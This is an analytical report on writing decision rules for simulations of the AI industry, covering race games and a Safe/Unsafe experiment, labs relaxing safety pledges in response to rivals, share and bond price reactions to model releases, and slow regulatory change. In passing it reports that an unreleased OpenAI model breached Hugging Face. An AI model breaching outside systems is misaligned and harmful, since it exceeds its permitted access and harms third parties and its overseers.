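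Later work by the same group changed which developers compete with each other and what regulators can do. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks in which a few had many more competitors than the rest. Unsafe play became less common in almost all conditions, which reduced the need for regulation. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing all Unsafe play suppresses useful risk-taking in the low-risk region, but punishing only developers who broke a voluntary safety pledge avoids this problem. The White House Accord has the voluntary pledge but lacks the punishment this result depends on.

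### Does anyone in these models choose?

Evolutionary models seem an odd way to describe companies. In these models, strategies spread through a population much as genes do, and nobody looks ahead. The frontier of AI has perhaps half a dozen labs, a small population for such a model, and a lab destroyed by a disaster cannot learn from it. Part of this criticism comes from inside the field. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) accept that evolutionary models mostly leave out the thinking that produces behaviour, and that actors who make the same choice for different reasons may learn different things from it.

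The copying formula doesn't require anyone to go out of business. A developer compares its results with another's and adopts the other's strategy if those results are better. That is a choice, although one based on the past. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes such models in terms of trial and error, imitation and learning by reinforcement. A forecaster also doesn't need the stronger claim that selection eventually makes people behave as if they were rational. Weibull (1994), in *The 'as if' Approach to Game Theory*, set out three results that support that claim and four possible obstacles to it. The forecaster only needs imitation to describe the next few moves.

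This reply is convincing for things labs can see, such as a rival's downloads and revenue. But a lab cannot see how much a rival saved by shortening a safety test, and a catastrophe that has never happened has not reduced anyone's payoffs. On safety, labs may be more likely to copy what rivals do than to copy whichever rival profits most. The conditionally Safe strategy copies conduct in this way, and a recent experiment offers some evidence on whether people do too.

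### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game and recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

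Playing Safe moved a player forward one step, and playing Unsafe moved them one and a half. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize. A winner then faced a chance of losing everything. That chance was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk.

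The expected totals below come from the payoffs Fernández Domingos and Han derive for players who never change their move. The equilibrium column covers a slightly larger game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Play in equilibrium | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
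|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | All Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | All Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | All Safe | 56% |

At 60%, two always-Safe players would each earn more than twice as much as two Unsafe ones. But an opponent who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards wins by half a step at little risk, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium. At 90%, winning the prize is so dangerous that a player facing an Unsafe opponent does better by trailing slightly, and players who start Safe and copy each other stay Safe.

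A rational-actor modeller using this four-strategy game would therefore have forecast a collapse in Unsafe play between the 60% and 90% groups, but the two groups behaved almost identically. A modeller who expected people to respond gradually to risk would also have been wrong, as were Fernández Domingos and Han, who had *preregistered* (publicly recorded before collecting data) the hypothesis that the 90% group would play Safe more often.

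The other preregistered hypothesis was that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, from a sure 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The pick did not predict Unsafe play in the race, so neither preregistered hypothesis was supported.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after an updated model suggested that differences would be clearer at low risk. People in that group played Unsafe more often, but the comparison is shaky because the groups took part at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

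### Following the rival's last move

The finding that holds up best, which was not preregistered, is that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a logistic regression, the coefficient on the opponent's last move is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This estimate is for a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average. A simpler regression, without interactions between factors, gives a coefficient of 0.832, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

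The size of the effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression for testing risk preferences allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect certain pairs being more reckless from the start. All the factors together also explain little of the variation from one choice to the next. The experiment is suggestive evidence for a tit-for-tat rule, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

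The title of their paper makes a different claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The evidence is a coefficient of −0.296 on a player's lead in steps, which is just significant (*p* = 0.048). Each step ahead lowers the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, an interaction term adds 0.466 and makes the coefficient positive. Adding up the published coefficients gives four cases.

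| Previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

After an Unsafe move, players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe again more than players who were behind, although the positive estimates are small and may not differ from zero. This was the more common situation, since 58% of all choices were Unsafe. When the regression ignores interactions, the overall effect of a lead is also slightly positive and not significant at the 5% level. The data support only the narrower claim that people who have so far been careful may become less careful when they fall behind. A modeller who based a rule for labs on the paper's title would go much further and have a lab in second place always cut safety.

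### From volunteers to firms

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a copying model with the four strategies to the results. In the best fit, the intensity of selection is 0.01, which means that a player has only a 55% chance of copying a strategy that earned 20 units more than their own. Players in this fit also have a 5% chance of switching strategy at random.

This is a weak success for the model. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and, because they mirror each other, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe. Participants played Unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time. The fitted model gets close to the data partly by making payoffs matter very little, and Fernández Domingos and Han chose its parameters after seeing the results. Keeping β at 0.01 and predicting behaviour in a new version of the game would be a stronger test.

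Even a decision rule that fit the volunteers' choices well might not describe companies. A participant had about twenty minutes and a few pounds at stake. A lab has a board, staff who disagree and months to reconsider, which could make it either steadier than a volunteer or slower to admit a mistake. Experiments with students raise the same difficulty. The volunteers also saw exactly how safely their opponents had played, while labs see a rival's product long before they learn how it was tested, if they ever do.

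The game also differs in that only the winner is in danger, so losing is safe. In the race models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe hits firms that dropped out as well. Shared danger might make players more cautious or less, and this experiment cannot show which. A modeller can reasonably take from it the form of a rule, in which a lab's safety effort depends on what its rivals visibly did last, but has to estimate the strength of that response from the labs' own record.

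### What the labs' policies say about rivals

Some labs have already written such a rule down. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described changes to the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

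1. confirm that the risk landscape has really changed;
2. announce publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's safeguards, the last condition stops two labs that both follow the clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Once one lab has lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the other has no reason to lower its own. Safeguards fall further only if a lab without such a clause keeps lowering its own, and that lab's safeguards then become the lower limit for everyone else's. In a simulation, this clause is quite different from a rule under which each lab matches or undercuts the previous one.

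In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By 18 August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after the Hugging Face breach and a decision that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The clause on rivals is therefore a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking in 2025 but may be changed or dropped in the rewrite. Both events that prompted the rewrite concerned OpenAI's own models, which suggests that a developer rule needs a term for the lab's own accidents as well as one for its rivals.

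Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped this pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a remark from Time magazine in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competitors "blazing ahead" as the reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from inside the company, points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Version 3.4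 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The retreat fits the rule of relaxing a commitment when rivals lack it, and Anthropic explained it in those terms. But a company that expected to miss its own deadline for protections would also have changed the policy, lowering its aspiration level in Simon's terms. The retreat is consistent with a rational-actor model too, since in Gan's model one lab that slows down alone leaves most of the danger in place. A single event can't separate these explanations, but the rule about rivals predicts that Anthropic would restore its commitment if rivals made binding commitments to pause. A company that had found the pledge too burdensome would look for another reason not to restore it.

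### Claude Opus 5, days after Kimi K3

Rules about release dates are easier to check because the dates are public. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which unsettled investors and competitors. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Google also released new models. Taboga reports speculation that American labs hold back trained models to release when a competitor advances, but says no public evidence confirms it.

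A developer might follow the rule that if a rival's release threatens one of its products, it releases a finished model it has been holding back. The speed of the reply to Kimi K3 supports this rule. No lab can train a large model in a few days, so any reaction must have been a decision about when to publish an existing one.

But Kimi K3 came third on the index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule of matching the leader gave Anthropic no reason to act. A rule of defending each product separately would have given it one, because Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced, and Taboga calculates that running the index's tests cost 35% less with Kimi K3.

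It may also have been a coincidence. If four labs each release a major model every eight weeks, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them releases a model in the week after a given rival's release is about 41%. One quick reply is therefore weak evidence for the rule, and commentators are more likely to notice quick replies than weeks when nothing happened. An unreleased model doesn't prove that a lab is keeping a reserve, either. OpenAI had unreleased models in the summer of 2026 too, including the one that breached Hugging Face, and from outside, a model in safety testing looks the same as one that a lab is saving for the right moment.

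A forecaster could test the rule by counting how many of the leading labs' major releases over two or three years came within a week of a rival's, and comparing that count with the number expected if the labs' schedules were independent. If the excess is small, the release rule in a simulation should follow each lab's own calendar. If it is large, the forecaster would next need to find out when the models finished training, because a lab that shortened its safety tests to respond quickly would produce the same pattern of release dates as one that had a finished model waiting.

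## Writing decision rules for investors

A forecaster has to piece together release dates and policy documents to learn how labs react to a rival's model. Investors are easier to watch because share and bond prices change every trading day, but it is harder to tell what they were reacting to because a lot of other news arrives on the same days. A rule that describes share prices may also fail to describe how investors decide whether to fund a lab.

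### Expecting more of the same

The best-known behavioural rule for investors is *extrapolation*, which means forecasting by assuming that recent growth will continue. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, model it as a weighted average of past price changes, with weights that fade over time. The same rule works with percentage returns. If *r*₁ is the latest return, *r*₂ the one before it and so on, the expected return is

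*X* = (1 − θ)(*r*₁ + θ*r*₂ + θ²*r*₃ + …)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the longer the investor's memory.

Suppose a share returns 8% in the month of a capability release, 4% the month after and −6% in the third month, and investors initially expected a return of zero. With θ = 0.5, the weights on these returns are 0.5 for the latest, 0.25 for the middle and 0.125 for the earliest, so the expected return for the fourth month is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 8 = −1%. With θ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the expected return is about +0.4%. Investors with short memories would sell, while those with long memories would buy, so a modeller who has no estimate of θ cannot predict even the direction of trading.

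Extrapolators also affect the prices they extrapolate from. In the model of Barberis and colleagues, they trade with *fundamental traders*, who buy when the price is below their estimate of what the asset will eventually pay and sell when it is above. In a simplified version with equal numbers of each and no allowance for risk, the price equals the fundamental value plus the price change that extrapolators expect. Suppose θ is 0.5 and one piece of good news raises the fundamental value from $100 to $110. The price goes straight to $110. With no further news, extrapolators then expect another $5 rise, which pushes the price to $115, where it stays for one more period. Because it has stopped rising, they expect less, and the price falls to $112.50, then $110, then $108.75.

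In the full model, extrapolators give about a tenth of their attention to whether the asset is overpriced, and this share varies at random. No one can bet on the price falling. After a run of good news, the price can climb so high that the fundamental traders sell everything and leave the extrapolators to trade among themselves. When the good news tails off, the extrapolators become less enthusiastic, and the price drops until the fundamental traders come back. The biggest bubbles follow news that keeps getting better for a while and then fades, a pattern that could easily describe a series of AI releases. The model also predicts that trading volume will rise after high returns, and Barberis and colleagues find this pattern in four historical bubbles.

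The rule describes what happens after a price has moved, but not what moves it in the first place. A simulation therefore also needs a rule for how investors respond to the release itself.

### A boom and bust without mistakes

Prices can also rise and fall without anyone extrapolating. In Pástor and Veronesi's (2009) account, investors do not know how productive a new technology will be and learn as companies try it out. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, describe the mechanism that matters most for prices. While few companies use the technology, its failure would hurt only a small part of the economy. Once adoption is widespread, investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they want a higher return for bearing it.

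Share prices can rise and then fall even when all the news is good and investors make no errors. In an invented example, a company expects to earn $10 a year forever and investors require a return of 8%, so its shares are worth 10/0.08 = $125. Good news about the technology raises expected earnings to $12 a year, and the price rises 20% to $150. Then the whole economy adopts the technology, the required return rises to 10%, and the price falls 20% to $120.

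A price chart alone cannot separate this story from the extrapolators' bubble, but asking investors what they expect can help. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) point out that investors in influential rational models expect lower returns in good times, whereas surveyed investors expect higher ones. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six sources of investor expectations from 1963 to 2011. They found that expectations rose after high returns and tended to be high when standard models implied low future returns. According to NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations*, actual returns after such periods are, if anything, low on average.

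This is good evidence for extrapolation, but it concerns the stock market as a whole. *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross Section* notes that most earlier tests also used market-level data. A modeller who applies the rule to a single chipmaker or AI lab is also assuming that investors extrapolate in the same way for individual companies, and could check this by surveying the company's shareholders before and after a big release.

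### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors can react differently to models that look alike on benchmarks, as they did to two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Taboga compares the price changes after each release.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Period measured | 24–27 January | 15–17 July |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
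| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

In January 2025, the losses fell mainly on companies that supply computing power, while in July 2026 the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese AI labs. Investors' responses look the same both times if one considers only the S&P 500.

Taboga's explanation is that the releases gave investors different economic information. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It also reported spending about $5.6 million on the main training of the underlying model, excluding earlier research, compared with an estimated $79 million or so for GPT-4. If strong models were that cheap to make, companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3's release included no similar claim about training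 costs. At $15 per million output tokens, it was priced much closer to its American rivals, and investors learned that there was one more credible supplier. This was worst for Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had until then been the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights. Alibaba and Tencent also publish models with downloadable weights, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

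A modeller could turn this into a rule. If a release shows that strong models are cheaper to make, investors mark down the chip suppliers. If it adds a competitor at existing prices, they mark down the labs that sell the most similar product and have little else to sell.

Taboga warns against reading the figures as effects of the releases. Both periods were in earnings season, when companies report their results, and the July one also overlapped with a wider repricing of semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news may have hidden part of the releases' effect as well as added to the falls, so the falls are not upper limits on that effect. Taboga measures from one closing price to another, over one trading day in January and two in July.

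### Why prices moved late in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, and the big fall came the following Monday. The delay could be a case of *limited attention*, where information is public but too few investors have noticed it. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in a technical report on 27 December 2024, four weeks before the sell-off.

Waiting could also have been reasonable. DeepSeek's cost figures came mostly from the company itself, and analysts later doubted them. Between the model's release and the fall in share prices, adoption figures and outside analyses began to circulate. An investor who ignored an unverified claim and acted once others had tested the model would have been responding rationally to new information.

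After Kimi K3, prices reacted almost at once. Investors may have been paying closer attention because of what happened with R1, or they may have been waiting for independent evidence, which they had once the testing company Artificial Analysis published its assessment the day after the release. The contrast with R1 therefore does not favour either explanation.

Some facts would help to decide between them:

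- The exact order of events. If prices move when a new independent test appears, investors are probably responding to information. If they move when newspapers repeat something specialists could already read, attention is the likelier cause.
- Whether public information on release day predicts returns over the following week. Under limited attention it should, across many releases, and an attentive investor could make money from it. Under rational updating it should not.
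- Whether the first move usually reverses. A regular recovery within weeks would point to overreaction, which neither explanation predicts by itself.

The answer matters less in many simulations, because a model that advances one month at a time can treat both reactions as immediate.

### How an event study works

Researchers use an *event study* to separate the effect of a piece of news from a share's ordinary movements. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses a standard version. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with a benchmark, such as a market index, using data from an earlier period, here about 120 to 20 trading days before the event. The *abnormal return* on a given day is the actual return minus the return this relationship predicts. The *cumulative abnormal return* is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event. For example,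 if a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the benchmark, and on the day of a release the benchmark rises 1% while the share falls 3%, the abnormal return is −4.2%.

Gong applies the method to early 2026, when Anthropic was promoting AI agents that modernise old business software. Over three trading days around 24 February, companies that maintain and modernise such systems lost about 6.4% relative to a group of other software and infrastructure companies. Banks, insurers and payment companies lost about 2.6%, although many run old systems and might benefit from cheaper modernisation. Gong focuses on that date partly because the differences between companies were largest then, so the figures probably overstate how strongly shares usually react to capability news.

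The same problem affects the two Chinese releases, which became famous because prices fell. A rule fitted to them alone would predict a sell-off after every release of a strong model. Modellers can avoid this by listing releases using criteria unrelated to prices, then checking how prices moved around all of them.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds. A share price depends on both what investors expect a company to earn and how much they value future money. A government bond's payments don't depend on AI companies' earnings, so its price isolates the second factor. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so bond yields (the annual return from holding a bond) should rise. Fear of extinction should also raise yields, because people have little reason to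 save for a future they don't expect to see. Greater uncertainty about future income should lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

The September 2025 version covers 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. For each, Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before the release with yields 15 days after, and took the median change. To see how often chance alone would produce such a result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time with 15 dates picked at random. The median fall in long-term bond yields was more than 0.1 percentage points. For 30-year bonds, chance would produce a median change this extreme about 4% of the time. The individual moves were no larger than usual, but they went in the same direction unusually often. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the reverse.

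In a revision dated July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extend the list to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, using the main releases of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also sort the releases by whether the predicted arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 dates) or later (13 dates) on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public. Yields fell clearly only around the dates when the forecast moved earlier. Over the 15 days on either side of a release, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance, after correction for the number of bonds tested, is 0.7% for that group and 98% for the other.

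Random dates are a fair comparison only if labs do not time their releases in response to each other, and some observers suspect that they do. Andrews and Farboodi therefore run a second test that keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the record of bond yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The result for the 17 dates holds over 15 days (a 3% probability) but not over 30 (12%).

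It is less clear why bond yields fell. In a simple model with one typical investor representing everyone, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. The earlier version of the paper estimated the fall in the chance of an extreme outcome at about 0.2 points. Other explanations allow growth expectations to rise. Gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy households that save much of their income and buy bonds with it, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

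The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved around both groups of releases as they would have around random dates. Nvidia's 17% drop after DeepSeek R1 is therefore a poor guide to how its shares will react to an ordinary release.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in these lists are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) adds many open ones. The study was motivated by a puzzling result. Added together, the estimated effects of the 2023–24 releases imply that AI news had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged only about 4.25%.

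Björkegren's list has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. In the 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than they had been 15 days before it. Around open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The evidence for the rise is weaker, and in some checks the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Pooling all the releases gives an effect close to zero, which resolves the puzzle of the implausibly large total.

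Open models tend to be weaker, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither fact explained the difference between open and closed releases. The direction in which Metaculus forecasts moved did not explain it either. This conflicts with the split in the revised study by Andrews and Farboodi, though their four labs all had closed flagship models. If open and closed releases have opposite effects, a list that mixes them could hide the role of forecasts. Björkegren tried to examine openness and forecast direction together, but the estimates were too imprecise to be useful, as were the results for shares.

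A simulation that includes interest rates should at least record whether each new AI model is open. The modeller should not assume that a stronger model raises long-term rates, even though the simplest theory implies it.

### Which shares gain

The S&P 500 may stay flat after an AI model release while some companies gain and others lose. Borri and colleagues examined this with records of 380 trillion tokens of AI use from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They estimated how closely each company's share price had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, which they call its *AI beta*. They then tracked the 20% of companies with the highest betas and the 20% with the lowest around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

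Over the five trading days after a release, the high-beta group beat the low-beta group by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduces the gap to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker. The result may be slightly overstated because the calendar lists DeepSeek R1 under 27 January 2025, when the market reacted, instead of its release date.

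The gap begins to open before the release and levels off about five days after it. This looks more like investors absorbing news than extrapolators chasing a rise for months, although Borri and colleagues follow prices for only ten days after each release, which is too short to catch a slow reversal. High-beta shares outperformed low-beta shares by about 0.6% a week over the whole sample, and also by 0.34% a week in weeks without any of the 29 major releases. A simulation in which investors act only on release days would miss a good part of that outperformance.

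A technology company does not necessarily have a high beta, either. The advertising-software company AppLovin has the highest beta in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD is near the bottom. The rule "AI shares rise after a release" is therefore too vague to use until the modeller specifies which shares it covers.

### From share prices to funding

Labs pay for their next models with money from investors, and share prices affect that funding only indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July 2026, so Taboga tracked them through futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. After Kimi K3, OpenAI's contracts fell by 5.0% and Anthropic's by 1.8%, but these contracts may trade too thinly to be very informative. None of the event studies measures private funding rounds, loans or lenders' terms.

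The clearest evidence is that a fall in chipmakers' shares does not have to reduce spending on chips. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, just after the DeepSeek sell-off, and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models led people to use far more AI. A rule that cut chip orders in line with Nvidia's share price would have wrongly forecast a slump.

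The evidence is weaker for a rule that a strong release helps its developer raise money. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. That is about 100 times its annualised revenue of about $300 million, a price investors would pay only if they expected very fast growth. But this is one company, and it may have begun preparing the listing before the release.

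Funding also differs from share prices in its timing, since prices change by the second and a lab raises money every few months or less often. A reasonable rule is that a lab looks for funds when its cash covers less than a set number of months of spending, and that only investors' mood at that moment affects the outcome. Under this rule, a lab with a year's cash could ignore a three-month slump, while one that needed money the following week might have to delay its next training run.

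The modeller still has to decide what investors will pay. One option is to set the valuation at revenue × (*m* + *aG*), where *m* is a base multiple, *G* is expected growth in percent a year, calculated with the same fading weights as before, and *a* is the strength of extrapolation. With invented values of *m* = 20 and *a* = 0.2, a lab with $10 billion in revenue is worth $300 billion when investors expect 50% growth and $200 billion when they expect none. No study of AI releases has estimated *a* for private funding. The modeller can run the simulation with *a* at zero and then at a high value, and needs an estimate only if the forecasts differ. Companies can also extrapolate customer demand when they order computing capacity, but that needs a separate rule.

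The largest gap is evidence on how investors respond to safety incidents. All three studies that use lists of events look at model releases instead, so they cannot show whether investors would pay less for a lab after an event like the Hugging Face breach. Bond yields cannot show this either, because in Andrews and Farboodi's framework they move in the same direction whether extinction or limitless abundance becomes more likely. A forecaster would need to compare the terms private investors offered labs before and after incidents, and those terms are rarely public.

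## Writing decision rules for regulators

An investor can sell a share seconds after reading the news, and a lab with a finished model can bring its launch forward by weeks. To respond to the same news, legislators have to notice it among many other demands on their time, find a majority in each chamber, win over a governor or president, and wait for the law to take effect. By then the labs may have released several newer models.

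Winning a majority also changes what a law contains. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Senator Scott Wiener wrote the report's findings into SB 53 that July. Legislators then weakened even this milder bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from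 $10 million to $1 million. A decision rule for a regulator therefore needs to output both whether it acts and how much of the original proposal survives.

### Long quiet, then a jump

Political scientists call it *punctuated equilibrium* when policy hardly moves for years and then changes abruptly. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) attribute this pattern to how officials handle information. They calculated the yearly change in each category of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were small and a few were enormous, with fewer mid-sized changes and more extreme ones than a bell curve would have. Other researchers have found the same distribution in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school spending.

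If officials weighed all the evidence by combining many indicators into one index and adjusting policy in proportion, yearly policy changes would follow a bell curve rather than this shape, because the sum of many separate influences tends towards a bell curve even when the influences themselves do not. Jones and Baumgartner checked this by simulation, using *kurtosis*, a measure of how much rare extreme values contribute to a distribution. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Combining five lopsided indicators with equal weights gave 2.94, while a weight of 0.8 on one indicator and 0.05 on each of the others gave 5.65. They infer that officials fix on one indicator and ignore the rest until they no longer can. For example, US policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners appeared.

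Vetoes, committees and organised opponents then add friction. In a simplified version of Jones and Baumgartner's rule, *S* is this month's new pressure to act and *A* is the total pressure, including any left over from earlier months. If *A* is at or below a threshold *C*, policy moves by only a fraction λ of *A*, and the rest carries over to the next month. If *A* is above *C*, policy moves by all of *A* and the pressure falls to zero. The table uses invented signals and a threshold of 10.

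| Month | New signal | Pressure (λ = 0) | Policy change (λ = 0) | Pressure (λ = 0.2) | Policy change (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 8 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

With no leakage (λ = 0), policy stays unchanged for four months, then jumps by 13 in response to a signal of 5. Attributing the whole jump to the fifth month's news would overestimate how strongly officials react to news. With some leakage, officials take a small step every month, which keeps the pressure below the threshold. Under this rule, a voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord could postpone a federal statute by relieving some of the demand for one.

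Jones and Baumgartner ran their own version for a million periods and found that any appreciable friction produced fat tails. But a simulation with high friction still had thinner tails than the real budgets, probably because it left out bandwagons, in which support for a change attracts more support. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) reports that friction rises with each stage of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, so a modeller should set *C* higher for a statute than for a hearing.

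The theory is harder to test on AI policy because there are only a handful of laws to study, compared with half a century of budgets. The bell-curve argument also assumes many influences of similar size. If one influence, such as the abilities of the best model, dominates the news about AI, policy would jump even if officials responded to the news in exact proportion.

### From bill to law

Most of the delay in recent AI measures comes from procedure, as the dates in the table show. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) tracks the Californian bill, and the California Governor's Office confirms the signing in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The dates for New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published safety plans and incident reports, come from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Mondaq's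 *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* covers SB 813, which lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the executive order that followed it. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two states' laws but adds compulsory audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Measure | Earlier step | Signed | In force | Signing to force |
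|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024, with duties phased in later | Under 2 months |
| California SB 53 | Introduced 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 378 days |
| RAISE Act amendment | Introduced 6 January 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 280 days |
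| Illinois SB 315 | – | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | 5 to 6 months |
| California SB 813 | Passed by 31 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 114 days |
| California order N-9-26 | None needed | 18 September 2026 | First deadline 16 November 2026 | 59 days |

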